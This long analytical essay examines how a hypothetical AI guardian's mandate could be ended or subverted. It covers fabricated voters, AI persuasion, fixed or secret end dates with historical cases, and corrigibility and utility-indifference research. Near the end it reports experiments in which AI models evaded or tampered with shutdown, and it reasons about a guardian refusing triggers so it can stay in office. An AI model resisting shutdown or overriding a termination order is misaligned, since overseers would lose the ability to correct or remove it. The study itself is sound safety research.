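The Act of Free Choice is evidence that a government can stage a vote in front of international observers and have the result accepted, but it is weaker evidence of how a vote to remove a guardian would go. The UN administration had left six years before the Papuans voted, so the vote confirmed a transfer of power that had already happened. Under the treaty, the guardian would still be in office on polling day. It might be able to report abuses even though it had no power to stop them. If it did, other governments would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

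A faction could not keep billions of voters in forty states under guard the way Indonesia kept about a thousand delegates. It would more probably control the vote in a few places and would have to produce enough false votes there to outweigh the honest ones elsewhere.

### Manufactured electorates

Suppose that *N* real people vote, *y* of them vote yes to ending the mandate, and the clause requires a share *t* of all votes. A faction adds *f* fabricated voters, who all vote yes. The vote succeeds if

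(*y* + *f*) / (*N* + *f*) ≥ *t*

Multiplying both sides by *N* + *f* and collecting the terms in *f* gives *f*(1 − *t*) ≥ *tN* − *y*. The smallest number of fabricated voters that will do is therefore

*f* = (*tN* − *y*) / (1 − *t*)

If 1,000 real people vote and 400 vote yes, the faction needs (500 − 400) / 0.5 = 200 fabricated voters to reach one half. To reach two thirds, it needs (666.7 − 400) / 0.333 = 800.

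The faction could also target the real voters. If it strikes opponents off the register, it has to remove *N* − *y*/*t* of them for the 400 yes votes to make up a share *t* of the smaller total. If it persuades or forces opponents to vote yes, it needs only *tN* − *y* of them, because each one adds a yes vote and removes a no vote.

| Method | Voters needed to reach one half | Voters needed to reach two thirds |
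| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding fabricated yes voters | 200 | 800 |
| Striking off real no voters | 200 | 400 |
| Turning no voters into yes voters | 100 | 267 |

If ending the mandate requires a two-thirds vote, removing one opponent helps as much as fabricating two supporters. In an extreme case of exclusion, Indonesia reduced an electorate of all adults to about a thousand chosen delegates.

The New York Agreement did guard against an inflated electorate. It limited participation to returning exiles and people who lived in the territory both in 1962 and at the time of the vote, so Indonesia could not have won by moving in settlers. A similar rule in the treaty would become unfair over time, because by year thirty it would exclude everyone under thirty.

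Until now, inflating an electorate has required false names, real migrants or a long wait for children to grow up. If the law gives votes to digital people (minds that run on computers and can be copied), a government could create a million voters in an afternoon. These voters might be conscious beings with real interests, and an audit of the register would find no false names. But if their maker had chosen their opinions, their votes would reflect only what their maker wanted.

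### Fixed voting weights

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers this problem for a coalition of countries that jointly builds the first AGI and might become a world government. If each person had one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power, by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Forethought therefore favours fixing each country's voting power in advance. It does not favour giving all countries equal votes, because each person in about 100 smaller countries would then have at least 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States. Forethought holds these views weakly, and they concern how to run a project rather than how to end a mandate, but the same reasoning applies to a vote to end one.

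In the treaty's referendum, each state could have a fixed share of the total vote, split between yes and no in proportion to its own voters' choices. These shares would not be for sale, unlike the tokens that settle bets on Polymarket. A state with 5% of the total could create a billion digital citizens and still control only 5%. If 40% of its real voters wanted to end the mandate and it falsely reported a unanimous yes, it would add 3 percentage points to the overall yes vote.

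Under fixed weights, a faction would need the help of many governments, any of which might expose it, whereas a single state could supply all the fabricated voters to an open register. The share of the vote that has to be false is the same in both cases. In the example with 1,000 real voters, the 800 fabricated voters make up 44% of the final electorate. If support for ending the mandate is 40% in every state, the faction would have to falsify a unanimous yes in states that together hold 44% of the fixed weights.

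Fixed voting weights become unfair to voters when populations grow at different rates. Suppose two states each have 100 million people and equal weights when the treaty takes effect. Thirty years later, one has grown to 300 million people while the other's population is unchanged. Each citizen of the larger state now has a third as much influence as a citizen of the smaller one, even if the growth came from ordinary births and nobody was trying to gain votes. If the new citizens are digital people whose interests matter as much as anyone else's, the rule is just as unfair to them. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate.

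Updating the weights would reduce the unfairness, and the coalition could do this if it renegotiated its whole system of government after a set number of years, as Forethought recommends. But states that expected the weights to follow population would have a reason to create people before each renegotiation.

### AI persuasion

A faction might prefer to change real voters' minds. Referendum campaigns exist to persuade people, but persuasion becomes corrupt when the campaign relies on lies or when the faction secretly controls a source that voters take to be neutral. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how much AI systems can change political opinions.

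*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight hours researching the issues.

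The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart. Voters deciding whether the world still needs a guardian would face technical claims that are at least as hard to check.

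Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A faction would therefore want these conversations to happen shortly before polling day.

The other experiment tested hidden persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

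The researchers treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive measure of opinion detected a slight effect. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Brief mentions also did little to persuade the people who saw them. Even so, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

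### What the experiments imply for a referendum

A firm that quietly changed its chatbot's instructions would probably not turn a clear defeat into a victory. If support for ending the mandate stood at 40%, reaching two thirds would take another 27 points. Even the 21-point shift from an open conversation would not be enough, and that shift was measured only among people who had the conversation, minutes after it ended. If a tenth of voters had such a conversation, overall support would shift by about 2 points.

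More people would discuss a guardian's removal than ever discuss basic income, so the covert method might find more openings, though interest in a vote does not guarantee this. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before national elections. They also expect smaller effects on prominent issues, where people have firmer opinions. Each conversation in the experiments presented only one side, whereas in a real campaign the guardian's supporters would have persuasive AI too.

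Small shifts matter when a vote is close to the threshold. If 65% of voters already wanted to end the mandate, 2 more points would decide the referendum. The experiments may also understate what a determined faction could do. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. The AI systems available near the end of a guardianship might also be far more capable than those of 2026.

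The supplier of a popular AI system would have a different advantage because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. If most voters used one firm's assistant and it gave better arguments for removing the guardian than for keeping it, the campaign to keep the guardian could be at a disadvantage even if both campaigns had equal access. Outsiders could detect this bias because it has to appear in the assistant's answers. Auditors in several states could ask the assistant the same questions throughout the campaign and publish any changes in its answers.

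### Supermajorities for termination

The treaty's two-thirds requirement partly protects against both fabrication and persuasion. In the example with 1,000 real voters, raising the threshold from one half to two thirds increases the number of fabricated voters needed from 200 to 800, and a threshold of three quarters would increase it to 1,400. A larger fraud is easier to notice, and fabricated voters would make up 44% of the final electorate at two thirds, compared with 17% at one half.

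This deters a faction only if each extra false vote takes more work or raises its risk of exposure. Forging identities takes more work as the number grows, but making 800 copies of a digital person may take hardly more work than making 200. A supermajority requirement also does not stop a government that controls the whole procedure. The Act of Free Choice was unanimous, so it would have passed any threshold.

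The drawback of a high threshold is that a minority can prolong the guardianship. Even if 60% of voters want the guardian to leave, it stays. It may then overstay, and the threshold also weakens the treaty's only direct means of dismissing a guardian that most people no longer trust. The minority need not be sincere, since the states with a motive to fake danger could also campaign against the guardian's removal just to gain time.

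A supermajority requirement also makes it easier to keep the guardian in place by faking support for it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 real voters want to end the mandate. To block them, a rival would need just over 400 fabricated no voters if the threshold were one half, but just over 50 if it were two thirds.

A high threshold may be the better choice for any single vote, but blocking vote after vote could keep the guardian in office indefinitely, as faking danger could. The mandate could limit this by making the guardian's authority lapse unless voters renew it by a larger majority each time.

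## Exploiting a fixed end date

The invented treaty's date clause ends the mandate after thirty years. Nobody can fake the passing of that time, and a rival cannot postpone the end date by staging an accident or blocking a vote. But everyone knows the date in advance, so a faction that wants power afterwards can prepare for that day without tampering with the trigger.

### Three uses of a known deadline

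The simplest way to exploit a fixed end date is to wait quietly. If a safety board decided when the mandate ended, a faction lying low would need the board to mistake calm for safety, as officials may have done in Afghanistan. With a fixed date, the faction doesn't have to convince anyone. It can follow the rules for thirty years, give the guardian no reason to look at it closely, and lose only time.

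A faction can also build reserves and reveal them when the mandate ends. The treaty does not forbid chips, power stations, trained engineers or untested designs, so a state could legally hold all of these and combine them on the first day of year thirty-one. Knowing the date makes this much cheaper, because the state can wait until year twenty-nine to buy its chips. Chips bought in year five would be obsolete by year thirty.

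Finally, a faction can delay the successor institutions so that none is ready when the mandate ends. The inspectorate that takes over from the guardian needs a charter, a budget and staff. A state that expects to be strongest without an inspectorate can dispute the voting rules, query the budget and ratify late. Suppose all forty states must ratify the charter, and each has an independent 98% chance of doing so in time. The chance that all forty do is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. The inspectorate would probably be late even if every state were honest, so deliberate delay would be hard to tell from ordinary delay. A safety board could wait for the inspectorate, but a date clause ends the mandate whether or not the inspectorate is ready.

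### Angola in 1975

Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and the country's new rulers decided to give up its African colonies. Three armed movements hoped to govern Angola: the MPLA, backed by the Soviet Union and Cuba; the FNLA, backed by China and neighbouring Zaire; and UNITA, at first the smallest military force. In January 1975 they met Portuguese leaders at Alvor in Portugal. As Country Studies' *Coalition, the Transitional Government, and Civil War* explains, the resulting Alvor Agreement set independence for November 11, 1975, and created a transitional government.

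The agreement provided for successor institutions. Portugal and the movements would share the ministries, the movements would contribute 24,000 soldiers to a joint army, and Angolans would elect a constituent assembly. Portuguese troops would begin to leave in October and finish by the end of February 1976, so some would have remained for more than three months after independence.

Keesing's Record of World Events' *Angola* (1975) gives the sequence that followed:

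- **April and May:** The MPLA and FNLA fought in the capital, Luanda, for a week, killing between 500 and 1,000 people.
- **June:** All three leaders signed a new agreement renouncing force. Fighting resumed two days later.
- **July and August:** The MPLA destroyed the FNLA's headquarters in Luanda. By August 11 both rivals had withdrawn their last troops from the city.
- **August 29:** Portugal suspended the Alvor Agreement but said it would keep to the date of independence.
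- **September 19:** Portugal announced that all its combat troops would leave by November 11, which removed the months of overlap.

Control of Luanda on November 11 mattered because other governments would have to decide whom to recognise. According to the minutes of a June meeting of the National Security Council (1975), Henry Kissinger disagreed that holding the capital was unimportant, arguing that in Africa whoever held it had a claim to international support. President Ford recalled that Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, had urged him to get UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, into office first, because Savimbi would then win the election.

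On November 10 an FNLA force with Zairean soldiers and South African artillery attacked at Quifangondo, on the approach to Luanda. The attackers had more than 3,000 men against about 1,000 defenders, but the MPLA and Cuban gunners stopped them. The same day, Portugal's high commissioner lowered the flag in front of a few journalists and left by ship. At midnight the MPLA proclaimed a republic in Luanda, and its rivals proclaimed another. The Soviet Union recognised the MPLA's republic at once, as it had told Uganda's president a week earlier it would.

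### What the date changed in Angola

The date did not create the rivalry. The State Department's *Telegram 61342 From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Posts* (1976) reports that the FNLA began moving troops into Luanda and northern Angola in November 1974, two months before anyone agreed on a date. *Negotiating Angola's Independence Transition* (2005) points to other causes, including turmoil in Portugal, divisions among the nationalists and weak leadership in Lisbon.

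Foreign armies also had their own reasons to intervene. Cuba sent perhaps 2,000 soldiers in September and October. State Department analysts thought direct Zairean and indirect Chinese involvement had strongly influenced this decision. They linked the much larger Cuban deployment that began in November to a South African-led offensive in late October. Cuban numbers leveled off at 10,000 to 12,000 only in late January, more than two months after independence, and most of the troops who decided that stage of the war arrived after the deadline.

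The date had more influence on when and where people fought. In June, the CIA's *DCI Briefing for 27 June NSC Meeting Angola* (1975) described each movement as trying to take territory and gain military superiority before November 11. The attack at Quifangondo on the last day of Portuguese rule is hard to explain without the deadline. But the MPLA had won the main struggle for Luanda by August, more than two months before the deadline.

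Angola is also weaker evidence of deliberate delay than it may seem. The movements never formed the joint army, and the CIA found that their ministers spent their time competing with one another. They may have failed to build common institutions because they distrusted each other, without any of them planning to leave a gap. Either way, the successors were not ready when Portugal left on the promised day.

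### Palestine in May 1948

Britain governed Palestine under a Mandate that the League of Nations approved in 1922. On November 29, 1947, the United Nations General Assembly voted to divide the territory into an Arab state and a Jewish state, with Jerusalem under international rule. The UN Palestine Commission, which was to carry out the plan, listed the latest dates for ending the Mandate and establishing the new states as August 1 and October 1, 1948, respectively. The commission would govern between the two dates. Most of the Jewish leadership accepted the plan, while Arab leaders promised to resist it.

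Britain announced on December 11, 1947, that it would give up the Mandate on May 15, 1948. *Palestine* (1948), a statement the Colonial Office and Foreign Office published as British rule ended, gives the reasons. Some 84,000 troops had failed to keep order, and 338 British subjects had died since the Second World War. Britain would not enforce a plan that most of Palestine's inhabitants opposed.

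The UN plan called for a gradual transfer of power, but Britain insisted on keeping undivided control until the last day. The *Report of the United Nations Palestine Commission*, dated April 10, described the consequences. The commission could not enter Palestine until two weeks before the Mandate ended. Before May 15, provisional governments could exercise no authority and the new states could not form militias. Britain would dissolve the Palestine police that same day and leave their weapons for the commission, which had nobody there to guard them. When the commission asked how anyone should keep order until the militias existed, Britain replied that it had "no suggestions to make".

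Britain warned that Palestine would have at most two weeks' supply of cereals on May 15, and the commission had no funds to buy more. The commission predicted administrative chaos, starvation and widespread bloodshed unless someone supplied enough troops to keep order, but the Security Council supplied none.

Israel declared independence on May 14, 1948, the British Mandate ended at midnight, and the armies of neighbouring Arab states invaded. In a message quoted in COJS's *May 15, 1948 Reactions of Arab States to End of British Mandate*, Egypt announced that its forces were entering "now that the British Mandate in Palestine has ended". In its *Cablegram dated 15 May 1948 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1948), the Arab League justified the intervention partly by the need to fill a "vacuum", arguing that no lawful authority had replaced the British.

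### Separating the date from the conflict

The war in Palestine was well under way before the Mandate ended. The UN Palestine Commission counted 1,977 deaths between November 30 and April 3. Jewish Virtual Library's *CIA Report on the Consequences of Partition* summarises an American assessment that found both sides ready to fight over a Jewish state. The assessment is dated November 28, two weeks before Britain named May 15 as the end date. But Britain had already said that its forces would be gone by August, so both sides were expecting a withdrawal.

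The end of the Mandate affected the timing and form of the war. Until then, an Arab government that sent its regular army across the border would have risked fighting Britain. That risk fell sharply when British rule ended, and several governments sent in troops within hours. Their talk of a vacuum should be treated with some caution, because the Arab League had opposed partition from the start and its message also cited the displacement of more than a quarter of a million Arabs. The lack of a successor gave these governments a justification as well as an opportunity.

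The commission blamed its failure on armed Arab resistance, British refusal to cooperate, worsening security and the Security Council's failure to provide troops. None of these problems follows from having an end date. Britain could have kept May 15 and still admitted the commission in February. It refused partly because it feared the commission's arrival would provoke more violence while British troops were trying to leave. Officials handed some schools, hospitals and policing to local authorities, which kept some services running but gave the country no central government.

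In Palestine, the departing power obstructed its successors. A guardian would not have to do the same, since its mandate could require it to help them. Groups building their own institutions while the official ones stall are a more troubling parallel. The commission's advance party reported in the spring that Palestine was already dividing in practice, without reference to the UN plan. A bloc that had spent year thirty training its own inspectors could similarly offer to take over when the joint inspectorate was not ready.

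### A deadline that produced a settlement

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of commercial communications satellites, also began with temporary rules. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the terms that governments opened for signature in August 1964. Members would receive a report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969. The United States would call a conference within three months of the report, and the new terms were supposed to take effect by January 1, 1970.

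The definitive agreement that created INTELSAT (1971) opened for signature on August 20, 1971, more than nineteen months after this target. The delay left no gap, because the interim agreement was to remain in force until the definitive one replaced it.

The stakes were also much smaller than in Angola or Palestine. Members were dividing control of a system they expected to cost about $200 million, and any government could withdraw on three months' notice. The interim agreement also limited how much any member could lose in the final bargain, because it required the permanent organisation to protect existing investments, stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, and give every party a chance to influence general policy. Neither the FNLA nor the MPLA had a comparable assurance about how it would be treated if the other took power.

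Intelsat's members had unequal power, but none could use it to conquer the others. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), managed the system, and each member's votes depended on its financial share. On the main questions, the largest shareholder needed at least 12.5 additional votes from other members. The United States had the technology, but it needed partners abroad to connect international telephone calls. According to a COMSAT oral history, the organisation had grown from 11 countries to about 69 by the time of the conference, and the newer members wanted a more international body. They could press for this change by bargaining.

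Forethought cites Intelsat as a precedent for governing the first AGI project under temporary rules. It argues that people will design better permanent institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Intelsat is evidence that states can negotiate a replacement for a temporary arrangement when they all want the service to continue. It provides little evidence about a negotiation in which one party could gain permanent military dominance by stalling. A single case also can't show whether the members reached a settlement because the stakes were low, because the interim rules stayed in force, or because they needed one another.

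The rule that prevented a gap also let any member that preferred the interim terms, such as the one whose company managed the system, keep them for longer by prolonging the talks. If a guardian's mandate lasted until all forty states agreed on a successor, a state that benefited from the guardian could keep it in office by never agreeing.

### Backward induction

A known end date can weaken cooperation long before it arrives. Suppose two blocs promise not to build reserves for the guardian's exit, and each decides every year whether to keep the promise. Each gains 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that bloc gains 5 and the other gains 0. In any single year, a bloc gains more by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

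Repetition can change this. Suppose each bloc will keep its promise until the other breaks it, and will then retaliate by breaking its own promise every year from then on. Let *δ* be the chance that another year follows the present one. A bloc that always keeps the promise can expect

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

A bloc that breaks it now gains 5 this year and 1 in every later year, so it can expect

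5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, and therefore

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation as long as there is at least an even chance of another year.

If both blocs know that year thirty is the last, both break the promise that year because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In year twenty-nine, each knows that the other will cheat the next year whatever happens, so neither gains anything by keeping the promise and both cheat then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year, so the blocs cheat from year one.

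Real governments might not reason so strictly. The argument requires each side to be certain that the other will follow every step. If each thinks the other might be loyal until someone cheats, both may cooperate until near the end. The guardian can also punish cheating while it is in office. But a ten-year penalty imposed in year twenty-nine would need a successor willing to enforce the last nine years. Supporters of enforcement would press the guardian to act while it still could, much as European governments moved to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 before their power to do so expired.

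Angola is an imperfect example of this unravelling because the movements had cooperated so little to begin with. Intelsat fits the theory better. Its members expected to keep dealing with one another in the permanent organisation, so January 1970 was not their last round. A guardian's exit is dangerous because it might be the last round in which the losers can retaliate.

### Random dates

Ending the mandate at random would remove the known last round. Suppose a public draw each year gives a one in thirty chance that the guardian will leave. The average term is still thirty years, but *δ*, the chance that the mandate continues for another year, is always 29/30, or about 0.97. With the same payoffs, a bloc that keeps its promise can expect 90, and one that breaks it can expect 34.

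A random date also increases the resources a faction needs to keep reserves ready for the guardian's exit. Suppose staying ready uses 1 unit of resources a year, and being ready when the guardian leaves is worth 20. With a fixed date, the faction could prepare for only the last two years, using 2 units to gain 20. With a random date that has a 1 in 30 chance of falling in any given year, each year of readiness uses 1 unit and brings an expected gain of 20/30, or about 0.67, so the faction would do better not to prepare. But if the prize were worth more than 30, the faction would do best to always stay ready. A random date therefore deters factions with a modest amount to gain, but is much less effective against someone who hopes to rule the world.

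The same costs discourage honest successors. Forty governments would have to keep an inspectorate fully staffed, even though there would be a 97% chance each year that nobody would need it. They would be tempted to cut its budget, and the guardian might then leave with no one prepared to replace it. The draw could also pick a date that is far too early or too late. There is about a 16% chance that it would remove the guardian within five years, probably long before anyone had a reliable control method, and a 13% chance that the guardian would still be in office after sixty.

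A year's notice would help the successors prepare, but it would also reveal which year is the guardian's last. Notice works best when the inspectorate can prepare faster than a faction can. If the inspectorate needs one year to take over and a secret stockpile takes three years to build, a year's notice favours the inspectorate. If the faction already has the stockpile, the notice lets it time its move. The draw that sets the end date would also need a certifier, and a faction that could rig the draw could choose the date.

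### Secret dates

A mandate could instead have a fixed but secret end date. People who did not know the date would be about as uncertain as under a random draw, but the guardian and a few trusted officials would know it and could prepare the successors in time.

Keeping the date secret gives an advantage to anyone who learns it. When the date is public, rival blocs can watch one another and prepare together, but if only one bloc knows it, that bloc can build its reserves when doing so is cheapest while the others do nothing. If ten officials know the date and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over thirty years is about 95%.

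If the guardian alone knew the end date, the secret might be safer, but the guardian's preparations could still reveal it. In June 1975 the CIA noticed that Portuguese forces were already crating heavy equipment for shipment home. A guardian that began training its successors or closing inspection offices would give observers similar clues. It could hide these preparations only by keeping its successors uninformed as well.

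| | Public fixed date | Random date | Secret date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can prepare for the exact day | Everyone | Nobody, unless someone rigs the draw | Whoever holds or steals the secret |
| Whether successors can be ready | Yes, if nobody obstructs them | Only by staying ready every year | Only if someone tells them |
| Limit on overstay | Clear and public | None, unless the mandate adds a final date | Real, but outsiders cannot check it |

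### Why a date still protects against overstay

A public date remains the strongest protection against a guardian that stays too long, because nobody has to agree that the time has come. A state that wants to keep the guardian can defeat other triggers by faking danger or blocking a referendum, but to defeat a date it has to change the mandate where other governments can see.

Both Portugal and Britain kept to their dates when almost everything else had failed. Fifty years later, the Portuguese officer Pezarat Correia recalled in Ver Angola's *Pezarat Correia MPLA FNLA and UNITA did not negotiate Alvor Agreement* that the date of independence was the only part of the agreement to survive. Neither government wanted to stay, so these cases offer little evidence that a date could remove a ruler who did. They do suggest that a date can hold even when the institutions planned for it are not ready.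 For a guardian, such a date would rule out an overstay but could lead to a false exit.

The protection also depends on how easily people can move the end date. Caesar's repeated renewals turned a temporary dictatorship into a permanent one, and an AI guardian's supporters could do the same if a simple majority of states could grant another ten years. Requiring all forty states to agree would make this much harder, but it would also let one state veto an extension that everyone else needed, if that state had prepared for the guardian's exit.

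A fixed end date cannot force a superhuman system to leave. But if the guardian were still issuing orders on the first day of year thirty-one, everyone would know at the same moment that it had broken its mandate, without having to settle arguments about safety or public opinion. People who wanted to resist would know that others had seen the breach too. Whether they could resist would depend on how much power the guardian had left them.

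## Whether the guardian should judge its own termination

Engineered triggers may seem a minor worry, because a guardian far more intelligent than any faction should see a plot coming. Goertzel answered a similar doubt, about whether the AI nanny would notice someone building a machine smarter than it, by asking readers to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. A guardian with that advantage would be unlikely to miss a forged test report or a stuffed ballot box.

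The comparison makes detection look easier than it would be. Goertzel's nanny has worldwide surveillance, but the guardian in the forty-state treaty is allowed to inspect only large computing centres. Its intelligence alone won't reveal a bribe that two people agreed on during a walk. The treaty also allows AI systems up to the guardian's level, so a firm could test its forgery on a system almost as capable as the guardian. If a laboratory instead found a real control method and timed its release to gain power, there would be no forgery to detect.

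Even a guardian that detected every fraud would still need the authority to act on what it found. If the treaty's safety board relied on results that the guardian had watched a firm forge, the guardian would still have to leave. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides the power to stop an AI system into four parts: what someone can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez is concerned with people stopping AI, but a guardian that wanted to stop its own dismissal might have the best evidence of anyone without the authority to use it.

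### Obeying or rejecting a suspect trigger

The mandate could let the guardian reject any trigger it believes to be false. The guardian would then always have a reason to stay, since nobody can prove that a declaration is completely free of fraud. Even an honest guardian might use this reason every time. If it demanded the same 99% confidence as a careful board, it would refuse to leave whenever it saw more than a 1% chance of deception. It would rarely put the chance lower than that while several factions hoped to gain from its exit. Its refusal would look the same to everyone else as that of a guardian that meant to rule forever.

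Goertzel doubted that an AI nanny would cling to power, because "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology rather than a law of intelligent systems. But a guardian could want to stay without being selfish. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to operate. A guardian built to keep people safe will usually expect them to be safer if it stays.

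Some existing AI systems resist shutdown when they have work to finish. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing important was at stake, and another team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. These models are now old, but *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites recent work in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task, and a false exit by definition leaves the guardian's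 task unfinished.

Requiring the guardian to obey every formally valid trigger reduces this danger but creates another. Nobody with comparable ability would then be defending the trigger. A faction would have to deceive only the board or the vote counters, and the guardian, the one party able to expose the deception, would be required to step down.

One option is to build a guardian that treats a request to leave as evidence about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an earlier result, the off-switch game, in which an AI system accepts shutdown if it is trying to serve a person's interests but is unsure what they are. Thorstad argues similarly that a human request to stop is a credible sign that carrying on might be disastrous. But the guardian would learn nothing about what people want from a request it believes is forged, so it would stay. Staying is right if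 the request really is forged, but a guardian that overestimates how common plots are could also dismiss an honest vote. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that systems of this type may ignore instructions when they start from inaccurate assumptions.

### Utility indifference

Another approach removes the motive to resist without relying on the system's judgement. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turned against humanity. A clever system would seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed adjusting the system's utility function, the score it tries to maximise, so that it would value being blown up as highly as succeeding and would have no reason to touch the detonator.

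Soares and colleagues studied a version of this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. Let *N* be the agent's score for its normal work and *S* its score for how well a shutdown goes. The agent maximises:

- *N*, if nobody presses the button
- *S* + *f*, if someone presses it

The correction term is

*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if someone presses)

The first part of *f* compensates the agent for the work it would lose, so the agent has no motive to prevent a press. The second part cancels whatever the agent expects from the shutdown itself, so it has no motive to cause a press. The agent recalculates *f* for each action it considers.

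A guardian's termination trigger plays the role of the button. Suppose that staying in office is worth 100 to the guardian, an honest exit is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance of a trigger this year. An uncorrected guardian expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Suppose it can cut the chance of a trigger to 10% by sabotaging the board's work, but this would also harm its own work and lower the value of staying to 95. It would then expect 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 if it sabotaged the board, so it will do so. With the correction, *f* is 80 and both outcomes are worth 100. Sabotage would reduce both to 95, so the guardian leaves the board alone.

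Now suppose that the only likely trigger is a forged one, and that the resulting exit would be very harmful, with *S* at −1,000. The guardian could spend 1 to secure the board's records and cut the chance of a successful forgery from 50% to 10%.

| | Uncorrected guardian | Indifferent guardian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves an honest trigger alone | 60 | 100 |
| Sabotages an honest trigger | 87.5 | 95 |
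| Lets a forgery proceed | −450 | 100 |
| Guards against the forgery | −10.9 | 99 |

The uncorrected guardian sabotages the honest trigger and guards against the forged one, while the indifferent guardian does neither. The forged exit is as harmful as before, but *f* has risen to 1,100 and cancels the harm in the indifferent guardian's calculation, so it won't give up even 1 to prevent a loss of more than 1,000.

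Soares and colleagues proved that the agent in their model will not give up any utility, however little, to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. It therefore won't make sacrifices to keep the button from being used, but it also won't make them to protect the button from anyone else. This falls short of their own definition of a corrigible system, which should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Carey and Everitt likewise note that an indifferent agent need not make sure it receives correct instructions, and an engineered trigger is an incorrect instruction.

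A guardian that was indifferent to its own termination would act, until it was terminated, as if its mandate would never end. It would still block the parts of a plot that interfered with its normal work, so it would close a firm's secret AI project but ignore a certificate the same firm had forged to end the mandate. It would also have no reason to train its successors.

The correction can even lead an agent to engineer its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected *N* without a press is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails too. A guardian with this flaw might arrange to be dismissed whenever its work was about to go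 badly.

### Later answers

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, addressed an agent's failure to protect what it will need after a button press changes its goal. In a simulation, an agent runs a factory that should make petrol cars until people press a button, and electric cars afterwards. The factory will later lose its ability to make electric cars unless the agent prevents this, which would mean making one fewer petrol car. The indifferent agent doesn't prevent it. When Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which the agent couldn't do a minimally good job after the press, the agent gave up the petrol car. A guardian with a similar penalty would have a reason to keep its successors' equipment working.

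Holtman also suggested a way to authenticate orders. The agent keeps working only while it receives messages signed with a secret key, and treats their absence as a press of the button. This would be risky for a guardian, because a faction could end the mandate by blocking the messages. The mandate could instead require a signed order before the guardian leaves, but a signature proves only that someone used the right key, and a faction could have deceived or bribed the signer.

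A method called causal indifference makes an agent prepare for every instruction it might receive without trying to influence which one comes. According to Carey and Everitt, this gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working but no reason to keep the human properly informed. A guardian built this way would keep its exit procedure working even if the board using it had been deceived.

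In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks an agent's goals instead of adding them into one score. The order is deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent that follows this ranking has the main properties that Soares and colleagues wanted. But the truthfulness goal only requires that the agent's statements be true, so an agent that says nothing satisfies it. A guardian built this way would not lie about a forged certificate, but it would need a separate duty to report one.

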